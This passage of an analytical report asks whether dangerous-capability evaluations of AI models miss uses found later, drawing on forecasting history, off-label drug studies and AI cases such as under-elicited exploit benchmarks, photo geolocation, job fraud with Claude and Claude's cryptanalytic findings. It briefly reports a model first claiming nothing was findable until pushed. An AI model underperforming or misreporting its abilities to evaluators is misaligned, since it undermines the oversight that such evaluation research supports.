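The researchers later tried the same thing with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The expected share in the table comes from people of the same kind who saw the full tree. The last column shows how far each group moved from the full-tree share for "other" towards the expected share.

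| Who judged, and which branches were missing | Expected share for "other" | Share they gave | Part of the adjustment made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made more than twice as much of the needed adjustment as students who saw the same tree. But they still made less than half of it, and only 29 of them took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that in a later experiment, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still did not adjust fully.

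The instructions had warned people that the main categories probably did not cover everything, so a reminder that a list is incomplete seems to do little good by itself. In a second study, people who saw a tree with branches missing judged that cars failed to start less often overall than people who saw the full tree did. Leaving dangers off a list may therefore make readers think the whole system is safer.

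Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offer another explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. An equal share is about 14% with seven categories and 25% with four. This cannot fully explain the car experiment, because both groups of students with incomplete trees gave "other" less than 25%, although what they knew about cars should have pushed the figure up. They seem to have neglected the vague category as well. Fox and Clemen also found that the bias shrinks as people learn more about a subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis still show it.

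The researchers had removed branches that any mechanic could have named. A use that nobody has thought of is harder to allow for, because no expert can name it. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust people's confidence that their list is complete, but it can't show how much any real list is missing.

### Can anyone list the uses of a screwdriver?

In *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2013) made the stronger claim that no procedure could list all the uses of even a simple object, however open-minded the person following it. People can use a screwdriver to drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent out the spear for 5% of the catch.

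He later developed the argument with the computer scientist Andrea Roli. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, reason roughly as follows:

1. The number of uses is indefinite. It is not 17 or 213, and nobody can tell whether it is infinite.
2. Uses have no natural order. After the number 7 comes 8, but no particular use comes after opening a tin of paint.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. An engine block makes a good, if heavy, paperweight, but this does not reveal that its corners can crack coconuts.
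4. No step-by-step procedure can therefore list all the uses of an object in advance.

Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A third transition in science?*, argue that without a full list of possibilities nobody can assign probabilities to them, which is close to what Rosenberg meant by ignorance. They also point out that uses depend on the user's goals and skills, and on what else exists. Nobody in 1690, for example, could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection. They call their case "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration", and doubt that anyone could find a formal proof.

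The second step is weak, because people can list things that have no natural order, such as groceries. In principle, a computer could print every possible string of letters, starting with the shortest and putting strings of the same length in alphabetical order. Any use that someone could describe in English would eventually appear, but nobody could pick out the real uses from the nonsense.

Kauffman and Roli answer an objection of this sort by saying that future uses do not exist yet, so nobody knows what symbols would name them. But people can spell new words with old letters. In 1690, a printout of every possible phrase would have included "short an electrical connection", but no reader would have understood it. They themselves mention Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every possible book, in which a book has no meaning until a reader gives it one.

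Nobody can prove that a list of uses is complete, but it does not follow that every list is incomplete. In 2023 Kauffman and Roli wrote that the number of uses was "indefinite" or perhaps "unknown", and if it is only unknown, somebody's list might happen to contain them all. Showing that real lists leave uses out requires evidence of how often new uses turn up. Some of that evidence is easy to find, since inventions such as electricity keep giving old objects new uses. A list meant to last a thousand years is therefore almost certainly incomplete, though one meant to last six months may leave out nothing that matters.

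*Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman co-wrote, separates the two claims more clearly. It calls writing down laws that predict how life will develop "at the very least" a "pragmatic impossibility", and says that some people think it impossible even in principle. Evaluators don't need to settle the question of principle, because a list of uses that nobody can complete in practice causes them the same difficulty.

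The stronger claim matters more for another of Kauffman and Roli's conclusions, that general artificial intelligence is impossible. They think living things find new uses in a way that no computer program could. But people have no guaranteed method either. They try things, and sometimes one works. A program can search the same way.

People can rule out some uses of a technology without having a complete list of its uses. Mokyr observes that biologists cannot predict which species will evolve, but they can say that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Similarly, an engineer can be sure that nobody will fly across the Atlantic on a screwdriver. Burden's proposal to measure a model's underlying capabilities depends on negative predictions like these. They work well for a screwdriver because there is so much it plainly can't do.

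*Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* agrees that a screwdriver's uses vary and change over time, but stresses that they depend on people's abilities, their social practices and the other tools around them. The uses are therefore less arbitrary than a list of spears and doorstops suggests. Someone who knows how painters work could predict that they will open tins with a screwdriver, which might be hard to predict from knowledge of screwdrivers alone.

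### What users know

Finding a use for a device means matching what it can do with something that needs doing. Designers understand the device, but the knowledge of what needs doing is scattered among the people who might use it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about whole economies in 1945, when he stressed the importance of knowing "the particular circumstances of time and place". The innovation researcher Eric von Hippel later called such information "sticky", because it is hard to transfer from users to designers.

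Howard Aiken, one of the pioneers of the computer, thought of it as a machine for solving scientific problems. In 1956 he said that if the same basic logic turned out to suit both differential equations and department store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". By then the British catering company J. Lyons, which ran bakeries and tea shops, was doing office work by computer. Its managers knew much less about computers than Aiken did, but they knew how much it cost to have clerks keep track of an enormous number of small sales. They had their own computer built, called LEO, and from 1951 they used it for jobs such as calculating the value of the bakeries' output.

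Airlines offer a similar example. An aircraft's fuel consumption depends partly on the jet streams, which are fast, shifting winds at high altitude. Someone designing an early computer had no reason to know this. Once weather satellites could track the winds, airlines used computers to choose the best routes. Rosenberg estimated that this probably saved well over $1 billion a year worldwide.

Users also outnumber designers, which makes them more likely to find new uses. Suppose, for illustration, that each person, whether designer or user, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running into a problem that reveals a particular new use. The chance that at least one of 20 designers finds it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 10,000 users, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. This calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent. Users who all do the same job would find less than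 it suggests, because they keep meeting the same problems.

Most people use objects in customary ways most of the time. *Lifeworld Analysis* starts from this assumption and describes people improvising when they face a problem that their usual tools cannot solve. For example, someone might prise off a lid with the handle of a spoon, or fish acorns out of an exhaust duct with a pen. A designer could have tested the pen for years in a well-equipped laboratory without encountering the problem that led to this use.

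People who test an AI model before its release are in much the same position as designers. They can learn a lot about the model, and they can hire biologists or security experts to advise on harms already on their list, but they know far less about the ordinary work of the people who will use it. Some of the knowledge they lack would help someone who wanted to do harm, such as a clerk with a grudge who may know which of the company's payments nobody checks.

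## Are the famous failures representative?

Writers on technology often retell the stories of engineers who dismissed the jet engine and officers who saw aircraft carriers only as scouts, because they make good stories. They could find such examples whether experts miss important uses often or rarely. The argument from history depends on these failures being common, so it needs evidence from cases that were not chosen for being surprising.

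### How surprises get into the books

Suppose experts assess 1,000 technologies and miss an important use of 50 of them. Misses make better stories than correct judgments, so suppose writers write about 40 of the 50 misses but only 10 of the other 950 cases. A reader who treated these 50 published cases as a fair sample would estimate the failure rate at 80%, when it is actually 5%.

This is selection on the outcome. If writers are *k* times as likely to describe a miss as a correct judgment, the odds of a miss among their stories are *k* times the real odds. In the example, *k* is 76, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 4 to 1. Nobody knows *k* for the real literature, so we can't calculate the true rate of misses from the stories.

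The correct judgments are also hard to find. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, remarks that people hear little today about innovations that turned out not to be worth the trouble. If an expert in 1920 correctly called a gadget useless, probably nobody has written about the expert or the gadget since.

Rosenberg took his anecdotes only from important inventions. This is less of a problem than choosing surprising cases, at least for someone comparing his anecdotes with a technology already known to be important.

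Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, also adds to the count of failures. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it ended, then asked how likely each of four endings had been. Those who had been told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

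Someone who knows what radar became will similarly find it hard to take seriously the US Navy's reasons for ignoring Taylor's letter in 1922, such as the lack of a suitable tube. They will then count the decision as a missed use, though it may have been a reasonable choice about money. Hindsight can also make old predictions look better than they were, because a reader who knows what happened can read it into a vague sentence.

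Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, was open about both the appeal and the weakness of this kind of evidence. Working at AI Impacts, a research group, he proposed four patterns from the technologies he had studied:

- The first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value.
- Progress often speeds up after it appears.
- Less famous advances usually come shortly before the famous one.
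- Experts still disagree about what will work when somebody makes it work.

He put the chance that at least one of these is mostly wrong at roughly 50%, which is less damaging than it sounds. If the four were independent and equally sound, each would have about an 84% chance of holding, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. How he chose his cases is a bigger problem. Most began as public suggestions of sudden jumps in progress, and the group favoured those it could measure clearly. The discovery of a new purpose is harder to measure than the speed of ships crossing the Atlantic.

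His patterns are therefore better evidence of how technologies improve than of what people do with them. One of his examples does involve a use. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain later developed it as an injection. Korzekwa's impression was that scientists in such disputes "mostly knew what they didn't know". If he is right, they were better placed than people with the ignorance Rosenberg described, because they were at least considering the right use.

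### Four famous quotations

Some of the best-known failures are little more than a quotation, and the quotations vary a good deal in quality.

Lord Kitchener, Britain's war minister, is supposed to have called the tank a "pretty mechanical toy". The International Churchill Society (2013) says he made the remark as he left halfway through a trial of the tank on 2 February 1916. The evidence for it comes from almost ten years later, when Sir William Tritton, one of the tank's designers, quoted it in court in November 1925 and newspapers reported his testimony. Of two reports in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, one has "pretty" and the other has "petty".

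The court was hearing a claim by a Lieutenant Bentley, who said he had discussed the invention with Kitchener in October 1914. Testimony that Kitchener had cared little for tanks therefore suited the Crown, which defended the case and won. According to Papers Past's *Who Invented the Tank?*, the judge found that Kitchener had taken no active interest in the project and had not realised that such a weapon was practicable.

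Tritton was there in 1916, so he may well have remembered correctly. But another witness, Sir Maurice Hankey, told the court that Kitchener's reason was that artillery would destroy the tanks. Kitchener knew what the tank was for but doubted that it would survive. German guns did destroy many tanks at Cambrai.

The evidence that the French general Ferdinand Foch dismissed aircraft is weaker. Quotewise's *Airplanes are interesting toys, but of no military value* attributes the sentence in its title to him without giving a source. Aviation Quotations has different wording, dated 1911, in which he calls flying fine as a sport but worthless in war. Foch may have said something similar, but opinion in the French army was divided. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Pierre Roques said after the French manoeuvres of 1910 that aeroplanes were as indispensable to armies as cannons and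 rifles. By 1926, Foch himself was calling the potential of large air attacks "almost incalculable", in a passage reproduced by the World War I Historical Association.

Nobody has found a source for the claim that Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1943 that there was a world market for perhaps five computers. IBM traces it to a shareholders' meeting in 1953, where Watson's son described a sales trip for a new machine. The company had expected five orders and got 18. The popular version turns better-than-expected sales into a blunder, though Rosenberg's account of the elder Watson's doubts does not depend on the number five.

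Western Union, the American telegraph company, is said to have dismissed the telephone in an 1876 internal memo as having too many shortcomings to be worth considering. No original of the memo has turned up. Western Union had its own telephone business by the end of 1877 and competed with Bell's company until the two settled in 1879. If it did miss the telephone's value at first, it changed its mind within about a year.

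Some failures remain after we remove the doubtful quotations. The astronomer William Pickering wrote in 1908 that it was a "popular fallacy" to suppose that flying machines could drop dynamite on an enemy, and three years later an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman troops in Libya. *Scientific American* wrote in July 1910 that anyone who expected the aeroplane to revolutionise naval warfare was guilty of "the wildest exaggeration". But Pickering's description of the idea as popular is good evidence that many people had already thought of bombing.

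### People who foresaw the uses

Writers and inventors had described several of the military uses years before armed forces took them up. In December 1903 H. G. Wells published "The Land Ironclads", a story in which armoured machines up to a hundred feet long cross the trenches that have stalled a war. Clément Ader, a French aviation pioneer, described an aircraft carrier in a book of 1909, before Eugene Ely made the first aeroplane takeoff from a ship. Ader wanted a flat, clear deck as wide as the hull allowed, aircraft with folding wings, and a lift for storing them below.

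The Brazilian inventor Alberto Santos-Dumont also foresaw military flying. According to dynomight's *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, Santos-Dumont's 1904 book presented warfare as the main practical use of airships. He listed reconnaissance, attacks on ships and submarines, supplying troops, and sieges. He was roughly right about these uses, though people later used aeroplanes for most of them.

These people are evidence against a strong version of the argument from history. If a use counts as foreseen once anyone has identified it, then crossing trenches in an armoured vehicle and flying from ships had both been foreseen by 1912. Kauffman and Roli may be right that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, but they could not cite the tank as an example of a use that nobody could have imagined.

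But an assessment depends on which uses the assessors have on their list. When the War Office turned down Lancelot de Mole's tracked vehicle in 1912, Wells had already described the use in "The Land Ironclads", published in the *Strand Magazine* nine years earlier, but the story had no influence on the decision. For an evaluation with a fixed list of threat models, it makes little difference whether an omitted use is unknown to everybody or only to the people who wrote the list.

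The difference matters a great deal for how to respond, because assessors can find a published idea by looking, and sometimes one reaches them anyway. King's College London's *The birth of the tank* describes the committee that Winston Churchill set up at the Admiralty in February 1915 as developing Wells's idea. There were already trenches to cross by then. Churchill said in evidence in 1919, according to newspapers in Papers Past, that Wells had visualised such machines years before.

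Looking more widely also brings in bad ideas, and Wells's own record shows how hard it would have been to tell them from good ones without hindsight. "The Land Ironclads" anticipated the tanks used at the Somme. But two years before it appeared, Wells wrote in *Anticipations* that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything but suffocating its crew and sinking, so an officer who trusted him on both subjects would have been badly prepared for the U-boats.

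### Uses that never came

Armed forces have also prepared for uses that never came. In the 1950s the US Army expected to fight its next major war with tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. It split each division into five battle groups that could spread out to make a poorer target. Plummer (2025) writes in *The Case for Caution* that these groups were too small to fight for long and that the command posts were too scattered to direct them properly. The Army gave up this "Pentomic" organisation in the early 1960s.

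The Army learned that it had organised itself too narrowly around one use of the weapons, but it never found out whether it had been right about the weapons themselves, because no war of the expected kind broke out. Plummer, a former Army officer, tells this story to argue that the American military should not yet reorganise around AI. His other examples are also failures, so he too has selected cases by their outcome, though to support the opposite conclusion.

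Lin gives more cases. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which uses electromagnetic force to fire a projectile, and cancelled it in 2021. The barrels wore out quickly, and the gun needed more electricity than ships could easily supply. The Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it.

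The rail gun was mainly a failure of engineering, since its intended use was clear and the Navy still wanted to hit distant targets. The Airborne Laser is a better example of a use that never came. It was a Boeing 747 with a laser meant to destroy ballistic missiles soon after launch, and a Secretary of the Air Force suggested that it might rank with the jet engine and the atomic bomb. Robert Gates, as defence secretary, pointed out that using it would mean keeping a fleet of 747s circling inside enemy airspace. Its supporters had thought carefully about the laser's effect on missiles but too little about the aircraft's vulnerability to attack. The programme ended in 2011.

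Lin's cases do not all follow the same pattern. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS, partly because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. Lin also cites a remark by Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defence secretary, that the most important military use of electricity came through radio, radar, satellites and much else that depended on further inventions, not through electrocuting enemy troops.

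He explains this mixture with Amara's Law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law fits GPS well, but it is hard to test because it doesn't specify how long the short run or the long run is, and a technology that disappoints for twenty years could still succeed in the thirtieth.

### What forecast scores leave out

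A better way to judge foresight is to collect predictions before knowing how they turned out, then check them all. Several researchers have tried.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. They counted a technology as having arrived if someone had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale, or put it into service, even experimentally.

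The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and other ways of handling information averaged 0.87, and forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. This is a good result for predictions made more than twenty years ahead, and in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) the same two researchers described it as "76% or better". The "better" includes the 89% of forecasts that pointed to research still under way and making progress. Continued research is a weak test of foresight, since an army may be funding it because forecasters recommended it.

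Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 reports, on subjects ranging from population to space travel, and found much lower accuracy. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span from the predicted date, so something predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Overall, 35% of forecasts succeeded, including 48% of those based on numerical trends and only 16% of those based on expert opinion.

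That last figure is weak evidence about experts in general, since nearly all of the 61 forecasts behind it came from a single 1964 study. Some were also hard to interpret. One was for a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

The two scorings differ so much partly because they use different criteria for a correct forecast. If a forecast made in 1995 was that some device would exist by 2020, Kott and Perconti would count it as correct if the device arrived at any time up to 2020. Under Mullins's rule, the device would have to arrive between about mid-2012 and mid-2027, so the forecast would count as a failure if the device came before then.

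An older assessment of 100 forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 used a different rule. According to Open Philanthropy, eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay".

| Scoring | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, military technology | It existed by 2020 | 76% (average score) |
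| Mullins, technology only | 128 | It happened close to the predicted date | 37% |
| Mullins, expert opinion only | 61, various subjects | It happened close to the predicted date | 16% |
| Panel of eight | 100, made in 1967 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | about 80% for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |

For dangerous capability evaluations, being wrong about a date is less serious than being wrong about a use. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods did best at predicting when. That gives some reason to trust experts on the events they name. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a follow-up for the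 Pentagon extracted 2,279 forecasts and checked 1,055 of them. The follow-up could include only forecasts precise enough to check.

That restriction probably removes many forecasts about uses, because it is easier to be precise about a missile's range than about a new way of fighting with it. Kott and Perconti dropped one prediction, a "growing role of information", as too vague, and they deliberately left out what the five works they assessed had predicted about the conduct of war. They scored whether devices arrived, so for the aircraft carrier they would have checked whether ships with flight decks existed, not how navies used them.

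People who score futurists' predictions also disagree about what counts as a good record. Holden Karnofsky, in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), judged that Isaac Asimov got about half of his long-range predictions right and Robert Heinlein nearer 35%. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, was much harsher about a different group and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu took his names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists rather than picking them for their results, although a striking success is one way to become well known. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* objects to how he judged track records.

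Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that it is difficult to learn much from any of these exercises, because forecasters seldom stated how confident they were and because nobody can tell how hard the predictions were without knowing how well a simple guess would have done. Mullins's study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but the grantmaker did not find the study's model of guessing convincing.

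Even a perfect scoring of this kind would answer the wrong question. Let *a* be the number of forecasts that came true, *b* the number that did not, and *c* the number of important developments that nobody in the sample forecast. Then:

- Accuracy of the forecasts = *a* / (*a* + *b*)
- Share of developments missed = *c* / (*a* + *c*)

These studies measure the share of forecasts that came true, but the argument from history is about the share of important technologies that forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts had an average score of 0.76, which is equivalent to about 62 correct forecasts. If only seven other important technologies appeared by 2020, the forecasters missed about 10% of what happened. If 62 others appeared, they missed half, and if 186 did, they missed three quarters. The accuracy is 76% in every case. Kott and Perconti call the lack of any count of missed technologies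 a "far more profound limitation" than the difficulties of scoring, and suggest it as a subject for further research.

### The new drugs of 1998

Medicine offers something closer to the missing number, because regulators keep a list of approved uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for particular conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use.

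In 2006 Harold DeMonaco, Ayfer Ali and Eric von Hippel published a study of 29 new drugs the FDA approved in 1998. They searched a drug database, medical journals and patents for new uses over the following five years and found 143, or about five per drug. They traced the first report of each use and emailed its authors to ask how they had found it. Practising doctors had discovered 82 of the uses (57%) while treating patients, independently of research by drug companies or universities. Company or university researchers had at least some part in the other 61.

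The study is much better evidence than a collection of famous surprises, because the researchers started with newly approved drugs and then counted the new uses that followed. Experts had examined these drugs for years, and new uses still appeared quickly. The figures are also consistent with the idea that users find uses because they know what needs doing.

But someone may have foreseen some of the 143 uses even though the FDA-approved labels omitted them. A company may suspect that a drug would help with a second condition but seek approval only for the first, because each approval requires expensive trials. Some of the new uses may also have been small steps, such as treating a condition closely related to the approved one. A journal report also does not prove that the treatment worked. The doctors were looking for ways to help their patients, so the study does not measure the rate of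 harmful uses. People who discovered harmful uses would have had less reason to publish them or to answer an email about them.

The 57% is a share of the uses that people discovered, not the chance that an expert assessment misses one. It is more useful for deciding where to look for new uses. Someone who followed only company and university research during those five years would have learned of fewer than half of the new uses from the people who found them.

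## Have evaluations of AI models missed uses that were found later?

The FDA keeps a list of approved uses for drugs, but nobody keeps a similar record for AI models, so nobody can count new uses as the study of the 1998 drugs did. The evidence consists of scattered cases in developers' reports, academic papers and the press. In several of them, people found that a model could do something its early tests had not shown. In most of these, either the tests had failed to bring out an ability the model already had (under-elicitation) or somebody had already identified the use. Developers had also listed the dangers that most worried them long before their models became good at the tasks involved.

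### Better prompts and better tools

In May 2020, OpenAI reported how well GPT-3 did arithmetic when it had to give the answer straight away. In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell suggested prompting the model to split a problem into steps. Google researchers led by Jason Wei published a systematic study of step-by-step prompting in January 2022, 20 months after GPT-3 appeared.

In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to the model.

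The same thing happened with a test of hacking skill. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses it as the main example of under-elicitation. The test involved buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. An attacker can sometimes exploit them to take control. In April 2024 Meta published the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of these flaws. Two months later, Google's Project Naptime gave the model some of the tools a human researcher would use, including a debugger and a way to run Python code. It then exploited 71% at the first attempt, and 100% when it could try several times.

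An attacker can often tell whether an exploit has worked, so one success is enough. If each attempt independently had a 71% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be 1 − 0.29⁴, or about 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because some flaws are harder to exploit than others. The test programs were also short and artificial, so even a perfect score did not mean the model could break into real systems.

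Evaluators sometimes fail to use well-known methods. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked step-by-step prompting or taking the best of several answers, known as "best-of-N". By then the Google study was more than two and a half years old. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and said it had started to track such gaps.

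### Photographs, prose and job interviews

Other cases look more like new uses. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image as it reasons. The next day TechCrunch reported that people were asking it where photographs had been taken. It was good at recognising cities, and even particular restaurants and bars, from small visual clues. A stalker could use this to find someone. OpenAI's system card for o3 reported whether the model refused to identify people in pictures, but not how well it could identify places.

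OpenAI had already thought of this use. It had measured the same ability in GPT-4V, an earlier model that could interpret images, and had warned in the model's September 2023 system card about the risk to people who do not want to be found. GPT-4V could usually narrow a location down no further than the city. TechCrunch also found that GPT-4o gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 11 months before o3, so some of what surprised people in April 2025 had been available since that earlier release.

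Models can also infer a lot about people from their writing. In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI warned that someone might combine the model with outside data to try to identify individuals. Seven months later, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models ordinary Reddit comments and asked them to infer the writers' locations, incomes and other personal details. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. OpenAI had foreseen the general danger, but the researchers showed how little information a model needed.

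Users of the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to act as an assistant, had similar experiences. The model reportedly identified Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, from a draft he was writing. This is only an anecdote, and the model could have learned from his many publications. But developers often train assistants not to guess, so a test of the assistant could easily miss an ability that users of the base model noticed.

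Job fraud is the closest of these cases to an unlisted use. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies, earning money for their government. Some could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English. They used Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the work. An evaluator could have measured Claude's programming and English accurately without thinking of this use.

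American agencies had already warned companies about the scheme in 2022. The workers had needed years of training before Claude removed that requirement. They were much like the managers of J. Lyons, who understood their own business better than any computer designer did.

### Claude and cryptography

The most important recent case is cryptography, the use of mathematics to keep data private and to prove who sent it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview could already find flaws in cryptographic software at launch. These were programming mistakes that programmers could correct. Anthropic then found that the same model could discover flaws in the mathematics, and published two results in July 2026.

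The first was an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate to become an American standard and had withstood two years of expert review. Mythos took about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance, to find a symmetry that made HAWK easier to break. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect anything.

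The second was an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer. Mythos sped up the best attack of its kind on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. An attacker would still need the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice, so the attack is useless in practice.

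These discoveries show how easily an evaluator could have reached the wrong conclusion:

- In the first AES runs, Claude reported that it had found nothing because there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then set up a more ambitious search, and the researcher had to urge it on several more times.
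- Two copies of the model looked at the key idea for the HAWK attack. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other made it work.
- Each attack cost roughly $100,000 in computing, which is a lot to spend on one item in a long list of tests.
- Two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the AES attack was correct.

An evaluator who had stopped after the first AES runs would have recorded no cause for concern. Those runs under-elicited the model's ability, although models had also improved quickly. Anthropic wrote that a year earlier, models could not break even the most basic ciphers. After the discoveries, Anthropic and several universities built CryptanalysisBench, a standard test of cryptanalysis.

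On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography. It had obtained them with unreleased Claude models, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers base codes on lattice problems that they believe even a quantum computer could not solve. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra structure. This structure makes the standards more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit.

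Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a quantum attack that runs in "quasi-polynomial" time on certain structured lattices. For a problem of size *n*, the computation it needs grows roughly like *n* raised to a power proportional to log *n*, which is much slower than exponential growth.

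In a simplified example, if an attack took 2^*n* steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it took *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, the number would rise only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The real attack takes far more steps than the second formula gives, because the exponent also depends on how many structured blocks the lattice contains. The standards increase security by adding blocks and keep *n* at 256, so they avoid the growth in *n* that would help the attacker most.

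CIRG found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards, making it much less efficient than attacks cryptographers already knew. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results support the security of lattices without the extra structure. But the panel expected someone to improve the attack soon. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing their highest practical security levels, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

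The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets these standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the standards (NIST, 2026). It also told organisations to replace older encryption faster than they had planned.

### Had anyone listed the breaking of encryption?

The July and November discoveries were not strictly unforeseen. People have used mathematics to break codes for centuries, and some of the first electronic computers were used only for that. In July Anthropic itself suggested that researchers should consider how to react if a model found flaws in encryption already in use. By September, AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* had given a broader warning.

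However, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does not formally list the breaking of encryption in its tracked or research categories. Neither do the thresholds on weapons, sabotage and automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect three weeks before the HAWK and AES results.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that its cybersecurity category covers encryption. It defines that category broadly, and its Critical level covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets, which would include breaking the encryption on a bank's connections. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) found that the plans it compared tracked roughly the same three areas, including cybersecurity, so other developers could give a similar reply.

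OpenAI's threat models for Astra covered finding and exploiting flaws in software, and its benchmarks measured that ability. Breaking encryption fits under the same broad heading, but it was missing as a threat model. Improving an attack on AES takes different skills and causes a different kind of trouble. A software company can often repair a bug in days, but replacing a cipher across the internet takes years, and nobody can re-encrypt messages that an attacker has already copied.

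Under OpenAI's criteria, cryptanalysis might well qualify as a separate category. CryptanalysisBench has offered one way to measure progress since July, and the harm would be irremediable because nobody could protect messages that had already been copied. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had objected that this way of choosing dangers covers only specific, named and measurable ones. In this case it left out cryptanalysis, because people could name the danger but had not yet learned to measure it.

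Some of these omissions are deliberate. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic said it was concentrating on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

### The unpublished weaknesses

Many people confused the lattice papers with a separate set of discoveries that became public the same week. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them about these discoveries, which affected some encryption in current use. The agencies said the discoveries did not "present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but did not say which encryption was affected.

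Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice results, and do not affect NIST's new standards. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models with the discoveries. The companies' wording does not make clear how much of the work the models did, and the companies are keeping their methods secret.

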